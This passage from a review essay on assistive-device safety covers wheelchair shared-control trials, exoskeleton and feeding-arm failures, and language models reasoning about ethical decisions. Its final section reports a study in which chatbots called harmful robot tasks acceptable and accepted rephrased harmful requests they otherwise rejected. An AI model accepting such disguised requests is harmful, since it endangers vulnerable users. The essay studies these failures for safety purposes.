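| Driver | Incidents | Runs without an incident | Skill score (out of 100) |
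|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65, ALS (a motor neurone disease), joystick | 3, 3, 2 | 94%, 94%, 94% | 91, 92, 90 |
| Aged 64, spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff tube | 16, 9, 3 | 72%, 83%, 92% | 84, 89, 96 |
| Aged 29, cerebral palsy with impaired vision and hearing, joystick | 33, 4, 7 | 55%, 85%, 80% | 49, 84, 79 |

Together the three men had 52 incidents without help, 16 with LUCI and 12 with both. The youngest driver accounts for 29 of the 36 incidents that LUCI seems to have prevented, while the oldest, who drove well anyway, gained almost nothing. The results are reasonable evidence that capping a chair's speed helps people who often hit things.

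The case for changing the chair's direction is weaker. With REACT added, the second man had six fewer incidents than with LUCI alone and the third had three more, but with numbers this small either difference could be chance. Practice may also have made the assistance look better than it was, because in the first of the three main sessions the men always drove without help first, then with LUCI, then with both. Loke and colleagues varied the order in later sessions.

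The youngest driver rated his performance at 92 out of 100 with both programs, 89 with LUCI alone and 75 without help, and his comfort rose from 2 or 3 out of 7 to 6 or 7. Yet his score for how often he would do such tasks fell from 41 to 35 when REACT was on, which Loke and colleagues take to mean that he would be less likely to use it in his own surroundings. They suggest that REACT's turns disoriented him because he could not see well, and he preferred a gentler setting on his last visit. If they are right, the people who most need protection from obstacles may also find it hardest to cope with a chair that turns by itself instead of slowing down without changing direction.

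One of the paper's six authors works for LUCI Mobility, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently, although the paper reports the case in which LUCI alone did better than the new program. A US government science agency funded the research.

### Rennes, Michigan and Illinois

Leblong and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these experiments, as part of a European project called ADAPT. They fitted a powered wheelchair with distance sensors and a program that slowed it and changed its path near obstacles. The chair stopped about 15 cm from anything straight ahead and steered around obstacles it approached at an angle. It also stopped if the user released the joystick, as an ordinary powered wheelchair does.

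Twenty-three people with neurological conditions drove the chair in Rennes in 2019. They completed each of three circuits six times, three with the program on and three with it off, in random order. Neither the drivers nor the two occupational therapists who counted collisions knew when the program was on, though some drivers may have guessed from how the chair behaved. The chair was 62 cm wide. The table gives averages without and then with assistance.

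| Circuit | Width of the path | Collisions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 0.65, 0.30 | 85.1, 87.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 to 2 m | 0.04, 0 | 102.1, 102.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1.1 m | 2.00, 0.65 | 173.5, 178.8 |

Only the drop on the third circuit was statistically significant, and even there, 11 people had fewer collisions with assistance, seven had the same number and five had more. Some of those five may have done worse by chance, but a clinician could not assume that the program would help a particular patient. Leblong and colleagues write in their summary that assistance did not slow people down, but their results show that it added about five seconds on the hardest circuit, a delay few users would mind.

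For ethical reasons, the researchers recruited only people who drove without difficulty, in case the program failed. The project later tested 18 people who did have difficulty. Their average number of collisions on the hardest circuit fell from 7.3 to 1.3, which fits the pattern among Loke and colleagues' drivers.

The University of Michigan's *CoNav Chair* study is the only one of the four that tested a chair driving itself. Twenty-one adults without impairments, nearly all of whom had never used a wheelchair, travelled 25 metres along a corridor past eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies, twice in each of three modes. They had 27 collisions when they drove manually, 18 when they shared control with the program and 158 when the chair drove itself.

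The difference between 18 and 27 was not significant, although the paper's summary says shared control had significantly fewer collisions. Everyone also used manual control first and shared control last, so they had already been through the course four times by then. Of the nine runs that ended early because of a collision, five were in shared mode and two in manual. With so few runs, this difference may be due to chance, but it shows why a simple count of collisions can mislead.

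In *Enabling Shared-Control for A Riding Ballbot System*, Chen, Mansouri and colleagues (2024) weighted collisions by severity. Their device, PURE, is a seat that balances on a ball, and the rider steers by leaning. It cannot simply brake, because it has to keep moving slightly to stay upright. Near an obstacle, it leans away to slow down, and the rider feels the resistance. A rider who leans hard enough can still push through it, so PURE takes less control from the rider than the other devices do.

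Ten manual wheelchair users and ten people without disabilities rode the device between cardboard boxes, through gaps only 5 to 20 cm wider than it. A light touch scored 1 point, moving a box scored 3, and a crash that ended the run scored 9. Assistance cut the average score from 2.5 points to 0.9, and the average time stayed at 25.9 seconds. Riders also found the course less demanding with assistance. But half of the wheelchair users preferred no assistance on the easier course. The wheelchair users also disliked the audible alarm more than the other riders did, possibly because it would draw attention to them.

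Together, the four studies make it likely that partial control reduces minor collisions in tight spaces, mostly for people who would otherwise have many. They do not suggest that taking more control makes people safer. REACT had mixed results when it added steering to LUCI's speed caps, and the CoNav chair hit far more things when it drove itself. Poulsen's lock-out rule, which has the chair take over completely just before a collision, would be a mistake in a chair that drives worse than its user.

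### The quality of the evidence

Small samples and artificial courses are normal in this field. *User Involvement in Robotic Wheelchair Development* (Chavarria, Price Torrendell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed publications from 2015 to 2025. Of 399 records, only 23, from 13 projects, clearly involved people with disabilities. Typical samples had ten or eleven people, and no research team calculated beforehand how many it needed. Leblong and colleagues' sample of 23 participants was large by comparison.

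The review's search terms included phrases such as "user-centred design", so it may have missed trials described in other terms. But finding a few more would not change its main criticisms. Only two of the 23 studies tested a chair in real-world conditions, one in a working rehabilitation centre and one in an office. Chavarria and colleagues warn that testing in idealised conditions may lead researchers to overestimate how safe these systems are.

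The choice of participants could bias the results in either direction. Most of the studies tested experienced users, often with more than 16 years in a wheelchair, and very few included people over 65. Experienced drivers have fewer collisions to prevent, so the studies may underestimate the benefit to someone who cannot drive safely alone. They may also underestimate the harm, since an experienced driver can usually recover when a program does something unexpected, but a confused or exhausted beginner may not.

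### From a test course to the street

Fewer collisions on a test course would mean fewer injuries in daily life only if, among other things, the collisions resembled the accidents that hurt people. Leblong and colleagues used walls of flexible plastic, and Chen and colleagues used cardboard, so that nobody would get hurt. In daily life, a chair can brush many door frames without harming anyone and then injure its user by tipping over at a kerb. No driving program can prevent a fall while someone is moving from the chair to a bed.

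The program also has to work as well outside as it did on the course. A corridor with eight whiteboards doesn't test how it handles cyclists, wet leaves or glass doors. An override can also cause an accident. Sudden braking might throw a person with poor trunk control forward, and a chair that stops at a dropped kerb could leave its user in the road. None of these experiments was large or varied enough to show how often such accidents would happen.

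People may also drive differently once they trust the chair. Two drivers in Loke and colleagues' study said they were starting to change how they drove to make use of the assistance. This might be sensible, like relying on a car's parking sensors, or it might lead someone to pay less attention to a kerb that LUCI has not detected.

They may go to more places, too. On the last visit, two men chose to drive up a van ramp, which their carers normally do for them, and said they felt confident doing it only with assistance. Another took the chair outdoors among people and cars. If a program halves a user's accidents per kilometre but she then travels three times as far, she will have 50% more accidents a year, and may still consider the chair a great success. Researchers would judge it a failure if they counted only injuries, and would miss the extra accidents if they measured only collisions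 per run.

### A trial that could answer the question

A trial that measured accidents, like one of users' preferences, would have to take place in daily life. A British study, the Health Research Authority's *An Assistive Powered Wheelchair*, shows that part of such a trial is practical. The plan was to attach sensors to users' chairs for at least five days and warn users about obstacles by screen and voice, both at home and in clinics. A later stage would help them avoid collisions.

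Five days is long enough to learn whether people like a system, but far too short to measure accidents. If 54.7% of users have an accident within three years and the risk is steady, about 23% have one each year. At that rate, researchers could expect only one accident if about 275 people each used a system for five days.

A better trial would last a year and assign people at random to three groups. All the chairs would carry the same sensors and keep the same records. In the first group the program would only record, in the second it would warn the user, and in the third it would limit the chair's speed, with an override button. The second group matters because none of the four studies compared taking control with warning the user. If warnings prevented as many accidents, there would be little reason to take control from a user who can act on them.

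The trial would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the accident rate at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 930 in each to detect a reduction of a quarter. A trial that counted only serious injuries would have to be larger still, because they are rarer than accidents. Several countries would probably need to take part, and the manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged for a year.

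The main outcome should be injuries that need treatment, to users and to anyone they hit. A panel could judge each report without knowing which group the person was in. The chairs would record how far people travelled, how often they pressed the override button and what happened next. Researchers should report accidents per year and per kilometre.

People who have been refused a powered wheelchair need a separate trial, since it would be wrong to give them one without protection to measure how often they crash. Half could receive an assisted chair immediately and half six months later. During those six months, researchers would compare all injuries in the two groups, including falls at home, and how often people went out. The people with chairs might well have more accidents than those still waiting, because those waiting would have no powered wheelchair to crash. A fairer standard would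 be the accident rate of people who already drive. More than half of the wheelchair users in the study of 95 had had an accident within three years, so a clinic that demanded a better record from assisted drivers would hold them to a standard that many other wheelchair users do not meet.

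## When stopping is not safe: exoskeletons and feeding arms

When a wheelchair's program cannot find a safe way forward, the chair can usually stop. Most powered chairs have brakes that engage automatically when the power fails, and a stationary chair stays upright. Engineers can reasonably treat standing still as safe almost everywhere, though not in the middle of a road. Poulsen's safety-first ordering relies on this, because if stopping is safe, the chair always has at least one action within its risk limit.

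A walking exoskeleton cannot safely stop during much of every step. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces the FDA's list of nine exoskeleton risks, which includes malfunctions that make the device behave unexpectedly. The list's two examples of these are unintended movement and "device stoppage".

### A foot in the air

Suppose an exoskeleton's motors freeze in mid-step. The wearer's body is still moving forward, and it will tip over unless something supports it far enough in front. If the body behaves like a pole pivoting at the ankle, the distance needed is:

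distance = v × √(l / g)

Here v is the forward speed, l is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Medical exoskeletons typically walk at about 2 km/h, or 0.56 m/s. If the wearer's centre of mass is one metre up, a foot or crutch has to reach at least 18 cm in front of the centre of mass. Late in a step, the standing foot is behind the body and the other foot is still in the air, so neither foot can do this. The wearer may also tip sideways, because her centre of mass lies to the inside of the standing foot.

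A paralysed wearer depends on crutches, a helper or the exoskeleton's motors to keep from falling. *Stabilization of Exoskeletons through Active Ankle Compensation* (2019) cites a survey in which wheelchair users and healthcare professionals named minimizing the risk of falling as the most important consideration in exoskeleton design.

Some engineers therefore want the exoskeleton to recover by moving. *ExoRecovery* (Orhan, Shafiee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that calculates, after a push, where the next foot should land and how long the step should take. The motors then guide the leg there, while yielding somewhat to the wearer. When people wore the device with its assistance off, their own recovery steps were consistent with the ones the program planned. This is encouraging, but these wearers could step unaided.

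The program also has to notice the stumble in time. *Ground Perturbation Detection via Lower-Limb Kinematic States During Locomotion* (Tagliaferri, Campeggi et al., 2024) describes a detector that compares the leg's movement with its normal pattern. In a pilot with five able-bodied people, it distinguished disturbed from undisturbed gait cycles with 98.8% accuracy, after a delay of 23.1% of a cycle. If a cycle lasts 1.1 seconds, the delay is a quarter of a second, in which a body that is already tipping can roughly double its lean. If the same error rate applied to ordinary walking, someone who completed 1,000 cycles in a day would face about 12 false alarms, and an unnecessary correction could itself unbalance her.

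Hip exoskeletons can help people recover from slips by applying a counteracting torque, according to studies cited by *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026). The paper combines several measures of balance into a single score for choosing how the device should assist. The weights in such a score determine what counts as good balance, whether an engineer sets them or a program learns them.

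### What exoskeletons do when something fails

The devices on sale are mostly simpler. The FDA's 2014 summary of the ReWalk, an exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries who can use crutches, is available from the firm Innolitics. It describes a different response to each problem:

- If the user leans too far while rising from a chair, the device sits her down again.
- If a leg hits an obstacle, the motor has to push harder than its limit allows. The device then buzzes, vibrates and returns the leg to a standing position.
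- If the main battery runs low, the device warns the user every ten seconds. A second battery gives her at least 15 more minutes of walking.
- If the main computer fails, buttons on the device can move her legs into a sitting position.
- If all power fails, her weight turns the joints while magnets inside the motors resist, so that she sinks slowly into a sitting position.

The manufacturer calls the last response a "graceful collapse". FDA (2016) compared the ReWalk with the Ekso, a rival used in rehabilitation centres, and noted that the ReWalk collapses whether or not the user is somewhere safe to sit. The Ekso locks the knees and leaves the hips free, as an unpowered leg brace does. A later comparison, FDA (2023), described two more devices, the Indego and Wandercraft's Atalante X.

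| Exoskeleton | If the user loses balance while walking | If all power fails |
|---|---|---|
| ReWalk | No fall detection; she has crutches | Sinks slowly to a sitting position |
| Ekso | No fall detection; she has a walker, crutches or a cane | Knees lock, hips move freely |
| Indego | Detects the fall and moves her into a less dangerous position, or lets her try to recover | Knees lock, hips move freely |
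| Atalante X | Depends on a safety rail | Depends on a safety rail |

Each manufacturer chose one response to power failure for every situation, so each response will sometimes be wrong. Locked knees suit someone standing on both feet with strong arms and a walker, but a slow collapse is better for someone about to topple with clear floor beneath her. The choice matters more as people use exoskeletons in more places. The FDA did not clear the 2014 ReWalk for stairs, but FDA (2025) cleared the ReWalk 7 for stairs and kerbs. If the ReWalk 7 still sinks into a sitting position when the power fails, a user halfway up a flight of stairs could fall to the bottom.

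### A hand on the handles

The Atalante X exoskeleton balances by itself, so its user needs no crutches and has both hands free. In April 2025, Wandercraft began a recall because the device could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) lists three recalled devices, in Pennsylvania and New York. Wandercraft promised more training and new instructions by 1 May. Until then, only certified operators were to stabilize the device, keeping at least one hand on its handles throughout each session.

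The FDA gave the cause as "use error", a finding it can revise until the recall closes. That may be fair if operators let go when they should have held on, but it makes it easy to overlook how much the self-balancing design depends on a person holding the machine. A designer who counts on somebody to catch the device should treat that person's strength, attention and reaction time as part of the safety system, and test them.

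Wandercraft does some of this with Eve, the home exoskeleton that the FDA cleared in August 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Wandercraft's *A new way to move* requires a trained companion to stay within arm's reach whenever the user walks. Companions take a physical test to show they can keep hold of the device if the user loses her balance. Wandercraft (2026) says the user and companion train together in five two-hour sessions.

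Eve also has strict limits on where it may go. It can cross a kitchen or a level terrace, but not a slope, a wet pavement, a crowded room or a street. These limits are easier to accept than they would be for a wheelchair, because Wandercraft intends Eve to complement a wheelchair, and its user can still go out in the chair. But the rules don't let her use Eve to stand up in her own kitchen when she is alone, even if she would willingly risk a fall to do so.

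### Fractures without a fall

An exoskeleton can injure its user even when it stays upright. People who have not stood for years often have weak leg bones, and the motors and the impact of each step load those bones. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarization sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened everyone, and the participant could stand for the 30 minutes the manufacturer recommended. The researchers suggest fragile bone and the force of the heel striking the ground as possible causes.

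A user without feeling in her legs may not notice such an injury. In *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation*, the first sign of one participant's compression fracture of the heel was unusual warmth in the left calf. Nobody could establish when the bone had broken or which of the study's devices was responsible. An exoskeleton that stops when the wearer complains of pain would not have protected this participant.

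The best comparison comes from *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomized trial. Of the 78 veterans assigned to walk in an exoskeleton, 15.4% had at least one serious adverse event, compared with 16.9% of the 83 who received standard care. The trial recorded 11 fractures, two of them related to the exoskeleton. Both happened during the first attempts at standing and stepping, without a fall. X-rays suggested the heel bones might already have been broken, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening. They had no more fractures related to the device.

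That remedy did not involve the control program. Another suspected cause, poor alignment between the device's joints and the wearer's, probably has nothing to do with the program either. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* says researchers often assume that this misalignment is behind wearers' fractures in walking exoskeletons. A safety filter that checks only balance would pass any balanced step, even in a badly fitted exoskeleton. He, Eguren and colleagues (2018) reviewed the publicly available reports in *Risk and adverse events related to lower-limb exoskeletons* and concluded that earlier research had not considered fracture a serious risk.

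### Seventeen reports and no rate

The FDA's later figures support the same conclusion. Its *TPLC* database, which follows devices through their commercial life, lists 17 adverse event reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025: two each in 2021 and 2022, one in 2023, and six each in 2024 and 2025. The most common named injury was bone fracture, with six reports, and separate categories list two limb fractures and one hip fracture. These categories overlap, since the injury counts total 25 across 17 reports, so between six and nine reports involved a fracture. Seven reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Only one lists an unstable device, and one lists a device that tipped over.

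These numbers cannot show how dangerous exoskeletons are, because the database does not count the people who used one safely. The six reports in 2025 would amount to one for every 50 users if there were 300 regular users, but one for every 500 if there were 3,000. The rise since 2023 could mean that the devices became more dangerous, that more people used them or that clinics became more conscientious about reporting. Some injuries are never reported to the FDA, and a report does not prove that the exoskeleton caused the injury.

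Published studies do not fill the gap. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found that only 36 of 87 studies gave any information about adverse effects. Falls are also hard to count because trials take care to prevent them from hurting anyone. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes two people who fell three times between them because of programming errors, and a third who fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught them each time, so a count of injuries would have missed these falls.

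Lifeward (2026), which makes the ReWalk, has released the most extensive figures. It reports that 3% of all devices prescribed since 2013 were associated with a leg fracture, and gives a figure of 0.3% for 2020 to 2025. It found no fractures among 97 German users it had followed since 2018. Lifeward attributes the lower fracture rate to better devices, training and patient selection.

The improvement is probably real, since 87% of the fractures happened between 2014 and 2019. But if Lifeward divided both numbers of fractures by all the devices ever prescribed, the 0.3% is just the recent part of the 3%, not the risk for someone who received a ReWalk in 2020 or later. The German result of zero fractures is statistically compatible with no improvement, because when none of n people has an accident, the true risk could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 97 people.

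A risk per device also doesn't account for how much people walk. Some of the German users took hundreds of steps a year and others hundreds of thousands, and an exoskeleton that is rarely used is unlikely to injure anyone. Fractures per million steps or per thousand hours of walking would be more useful, but Lifeward's announcement gives neither. In October 2026, Lifeward's *For Investors* publicised an independent study in which people had used the ReWalk for a median of 33 months without reporting any falls or fractures caused by it. This is better evidence about long-term use, although people who get hurt early are less likely to become long-term users.

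### Women, older people and users without feeling

An average rate would still not show differences between users. If misalignment breaks bones, people whose bodies differ from those the engineers designed for may face a higher risk. Lorke and Stefanou (2025), in *Improving research and development of wearable assistive and rehabilitation technologies*, note that hip width, chest size and sensitivity to pressure differ between women and men. Skin properties, which vary between people of different skin colours, also affect the muscle signals that some devices use to infer what the wearer wants to do. Lorke and Stefanou warn that a device that doesn't allow for such differences could injure someone.

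The FDA's documents show how this might happen. The Atalante X has adjustable legs but a fixed hip width. In 2014 the clinic version of the ReWalk came with several widths of pelvic band, while the personal version came with one. Users also had to be at least 160 cm tall, which rules out a large minority of American women and very few men. People below that height are not exposed to the device's risks, but a woman who is tall enough and whose hips fit the frame badly may be at greater risk than anyone in the trials.

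Nobody can yet say by how much. None of the 11 articles in Lorke and Stefanou's main review measured how such differences affected wearable devices. Lorke and Stefanou cite evidence that 39% of women give up an assistive device, compared with 23% of men, and that people who have given up a mobility device fall more often than those who keep using one. The falls may have other causes, such as worsening health. But if a woman abandons her device because it fits poorly and then falls without it, no regulator's database will link her injury to the device.

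The studies also included few older people. The early ReWalk trials admitted nobody over 55, and participants in the Ekso's two trials for spinal cord injury averaged 40 and 35 years old. Women made up about a third of the participants in one of the Ekso trials and about two-fifths in the other. Bones generally weaken with age, especially in women after menopause, so the trials provide the least evidence about the people who are probably most likely to have a fracture. The balance research has a similar gap, because Tagliaferri and colleagues tested their detector on people who could catch themselves. Regulators could require manufacturers to report injuries separately by sex, age, bone density and loss of feeling. Because there are so few injuries, manufacturers would have to pool their data for the comparison to be useful.

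### A fork in the mouth

For most of a meal, a feeding arm can stop safely. If it stops over the plate or halfway to the user's face, the worst result is usually cold food. But if each bite puts the fork in her mouth for two seconds and she takes 40 bites, there are 80 seconds of the meal when she could cough, have a spasm or bite down while the arm holds metal against her teeth.

The first protection is a limit on force. When a fork touches the roof of someone's mouth, the arm keeps moving until its program reacts, and the force grows with the distance it travels. If the arm moves at 5 cm a second and takes a tenth of a second to react, the fork goes 5 mm too far. A stiff arm that pushes back with 2 newtons per millimetre would then press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. An arm or utensil ten times softer would press with 1 newton. These stiffness figures are illustrative,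 but they show why a soft utensil, which also works when the power is off, can protect the user more reliably than a fast program.

The limit is harder to set. If it is too low, the fork will retreat every time the user closes her lips on it and she cannot eat, but a limit that is too high will not protect her. People can bite with a force of hundreds of newtons, so the program cannot treat every large force as a collision. The program needs a strict limit on pushing towards the throat and a looser one on the squeeze of a normal bite.

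Withdrawing at once can also be wrong. If the user has bitten down during a spasm, pulling the fork out could damage her teeth, while holding it rigid would force her to keep her head where the fork is. It is probably better for the arm to support its own weight but otherwise go slack, so that the fork moves with her mouth. When she lets go, it can back out slowly the way it came in. If she is coughing, it should then call a carer and offer no more food until she asks for it. An engineer can write all of this as fixed rules, and a user can change some of them beforehand, such as how far the fork goes in and how long it waits.

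Short trials of feeding robots in homes can show whether people manage to eat a meal comfortably, but they are poor at measuring rare injuries. If 100 people ate three meals a day with a robot for 30 days and nobody was hurt, the true risk could still be as high as one injury in 3,000 meals. At that rate, someone who ate every meal with the robot would be injured about once every three years. Carers also sometimes hurt people or feed them too fast, so researchers would need the same figures for human feeding to judge whether the robot was worse.

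### When every option carries some risk

Strict priority copes badly with a stumble. Suppose an exoskeleton can respond in three ways, with these invented results for every 1,000 stumbles:

| Response | User ends up on the ground | Fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 500 | 25 |
| Take a recovery step | 100 | 10 |
| Sink slowly | 1,000 | 6 |

If the safety limit is one fracture in 1,000 stumbles, the rule forbids all three actions, and the fallback of taking the least risky one would make the device always sink to the ground. But a user might reasonably accept four more fractures in 1,000 stumbles to avoid being lowered to the floor 900 times, especially if she could not get up without an ambulance, while a user with very weak bones might not. The user's values matter here even though no option is within the limit, and Poulsen's ordering leaves them out.

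The right response depends on several competing considerations, which gives some support to the Andersons' view that a device should weigh values for itself. But most of the relevant facts, such as the user's bone density, her fear of being stuck on the floor and whether she has a companion, are available before she stands up. A program that has a quarter of a second to respond gains little by working through them again. The few facts that change during a walk, such as whether she is on stairs, can go into a rule as exceptions.

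An exoskeleton user should have the final say before she starts walking, when she and her clinician choose how the device will respond to a stumble and decide whether the risk of a fracture is worth taking at all. A clinic that refuses exoskeletons to everyone with weak bones makes the decision about fracture risk for them. Having the final say in mid-step would not help the user, and the ReWalk's software rightly blocks a command to sit while she is walking.

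Having people settle the rules beforehand therefore works best, provided that the user is one of those people. This approach still needs the engineering behind fixed limits. The evasive manoeuvre in Ames and colleagues' method could be a recovery step, or a controlled descent that ends with the user on the floor. Engineers can calculate which manoeuvres the motors can complete from each position, but not which of two bad landings a particular person would prefer.

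The people who set the rules would need much better numbers than they have. Every exoskeleton should record hours, steps, power failures and losses of balance, including those that a companion or a tether catches. Researchers could then compare responses, for example by assigning some users' devices to take a recovery step and others' to sink. If fractures occurred once in every 100 years of use, a trial would need about 4,700 years of use in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a response that halved them. If users lost their balance once per year of use, the trial would need only about 47 years in each group to detect a halving, so losses of balance are the practical thing to count first. Counting them will not reveal much about bones that break during a normal step. The most useful data on those fractures would be X-rays taken before the first session and again after several weeks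 of walking.

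## Can a language model make the ethical decisions?

The Andersons' eldercare robot could weigh seven duties, but only because people had listed its six possible actions and worked out how to score them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not need such a list. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and many can also interpret pictures and video. A user can give a model a principle in ordinary words and ask how it applies to a situation that no designer foresaw. This removes a large practical obstacle to building devices that reason about values, though the devices may not reason well.

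If a woman's brother phones while a feeding arm is giving her lunch, she might say, "Hang on, I want to hear this." A conventional program would need a fixed command such as "pause", which she would have to remember. A language model could work out from her words that the arm should wait. If she began to cry, the model could apply a written instruction such as "never hurry her", even though nobody had listed crying as a reason to interrupt a meal.

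A device that chose its actions in this way would be an explicit ethical agent. It would also fit Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' definition in one respect, because nobody could guarantee it would always choose well.

### A slow model and a fast controller

Engineers usually don't let the model that does the reasoning control the motors directly. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. An ordinary program gathers what the model needs, such as the user's instructions and the latest information about the surroundings. The model reads this and picks an action from a list. It picks only one at a time because the results of physical actions are hard to predict. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model responds without picking an action. The model cannot skip the step that evaluates the results.

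Google DeepMind's newest robots divide the work in a similar way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that talks to people and plans a task, then hands the movement to a separate action model or to the robot's own navigation software. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also describes a pair of models.

A wheelchair user might say she is late for a train and wants to go faster. The model proposes raising her speed limit from 4 to 5 km/h for ten minutes. A simple program checks that the proposed limit is within the range she and her therapist agreed on, shows the proposal on a screen and applies it if she says yes. The safety filter enforces the new limit and still brakes for walls and people. If the model has misunderstood her, she can see the mistake and reject the proposal.

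The model's answer can also become a lasting rule. If a user tells her feeding arm not to offer food while she is talking, the model could turn this into a setting that makes the arm wait for two seconds of silence. The arm then needs only a microphone and a timer to follow the rule, so she gets much of the benefit of a language model without relying on one during meals.

### Decisions that can wait

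*VoLo* (2026) describes a robot that keeps moving while a model reasons about its task. The model checks the movement once every five seconds. In that time, LUCI would recalculate a wheelchair's speed limits 50 times, REACT would issue 200 commands, and a chair moving at 5 km/h would travel almost seven metres.

Some models are faster. Hansen and Xu write of "sub-second latency" in ER 2 but give no measured response time. They do report how well ER 2 finds the moment in a video when something happens, such as when a cup is full. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. That is an error in locating the moment, not a response time, but an error of that size would matter too, since a wheelchair at 5 km/h covers 1.3 metres in 0.96 seconds. Even if a model answered in half a second, LUCI would have updated its limits five times by then.

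Many of the decisions with the most ethical content can wait much longer. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Decision | Time available | What could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a child who runs in front of the chair | A few tenths of a second | Fixed limits |
| Choose where to put a foot after a stumble | A quarter of a second | A rule chosen before walking |
| Stop a spoon when the user turns her head away | Half a second | A fixed rule |
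| Offer another spoonful or wait | Several seconds | A fixed rule or a model |
| Continue down a kerb after stopping at the top | As long as the user likes | The user |
| Choose between a short route and a pleasant one | A minute | The user, with a model's help |
| Settle when the device may call a relative | Days | The user and others, with a model's help |

If the model in *VoLo* needs more time, the system holds the robot still. That would suit most wheelchairs, but not an exoskeleton in mid-stride.

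The connection can also fail. Developers use ER 2 over the internet, so a wheelchair that depended on it might lose access in a lift. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model that runs on the robot itself, but the planning would still be missing. Every device that uses a remote model needs a safe way to carry on when the model doesn't respond.

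### Four chatbots and a mobility aid

The best-known warning about putting language models in charge of robots is *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away someone's mobility aid. They then asked each of four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine that it controlled a robot with arms, cameras and a voice, and to fill in a table saying how difficult each task was and, in a second version of the test, whether the task was acceptable.

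| Chatbot | Harmful tasks called acceptable | Harmful tasks called feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| CoPilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

Azeem and colleagues count an answer in either column as a failure. Answers in the first column are more worrying, because in the second the chatbot may have correctly said that a robot is able to do something harmful, but it hasn't agreed to do it.

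Taking away a mobility aid was the only harmful task that all four chatbots called acceptable, so it must have been CoPilot's one failure. The request was to move the aid into a corner, with no mention of the user's permission. Azeem and colleagues quote wheelchair users who say "breaking my wheelchair is like breaking my legs". A robot that put the chair out of reach could leave the user unable to get to the toilet, telephone or door.

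Putting the wheelchair in the corner could be innocent, since a carer may well do that after helping a woman into bed. The best response is to ask her, but the form offered only "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Of those two, "unacceptable" was still the safer answer.

The chatbots' answers also depended on how people described a task. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This is a serious weakness in a device that takes spoken requests, because people who want to misuse it are unlikely to name the offence.

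In another part of the study, Azeem and colleagues asked two models to choose between people with different characteristics. When a robot needed help cooking dinner, GPT-3.5 favoured non-disabled people over disabled people by an average of 67 percentage points, although deafness, for example, does not stop anyone from cooking. Mistral 7B favoured disabled people by 35 points. A device with GPT-3.5's bias might keep offering to take over tasks that its disabled user can do well.

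Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe for controlling a robot if it fails even once. That is a sensible condition for selling a device, but their study provides little evidence of how often failures would occur, since they ran each version of the test only once per chatbot and never connected the chatbots to a robot. In Lindahl (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University article about the study, Azeem says that an AI system directing a robot among vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device.

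Newer models have replaced all four chatbots, so these failures do not describe current chatbots. The study is still useful as a list of requests to test.

### Constitutions for robots

One way to get better answers is to give the model written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a set of such rules a constitution. The best-known earlier example is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a story published in 1942. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

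These laws would make a poor constitution for a wheelchair. The first law puts safety ahead of everything else, however small the risk, and its clause on inaction would require the chair to stop its user from going down a kerb if she might fall. Anyone who believes in dignity of risk would have to rewrite that law.

The DeepMind researchers generated constitutions automatically and had a program amend them. The amendments could bring a model's answers closer to the desirable ones on a set of test questions called ASIMOV, and they tended to make the rules more general. General rules cover more situations, but it is harder for a user to predict how they will be applied. A SLEEC rule such as "call within two minutes of a smoke alarm" has one meaning, and software can check it. A rule such as "do not expose her to unnecessary risk" is easy to read, but it leaves the model to decide which risks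 are necessary.

DeepMind has since made the tests more physical. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), uses realistic images and videos of situations becoming dangerous, based on accounts of real injuries. The researchers also trained models to reason explicitly about a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift.

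The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a stop in an emergency, keeps the action model from attempting things it probably can't do, and asks a human when instructions are unclear. Parada's announcement gives no scores. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models on two related tests, one of following safety instructions and one of noticing people nearby.

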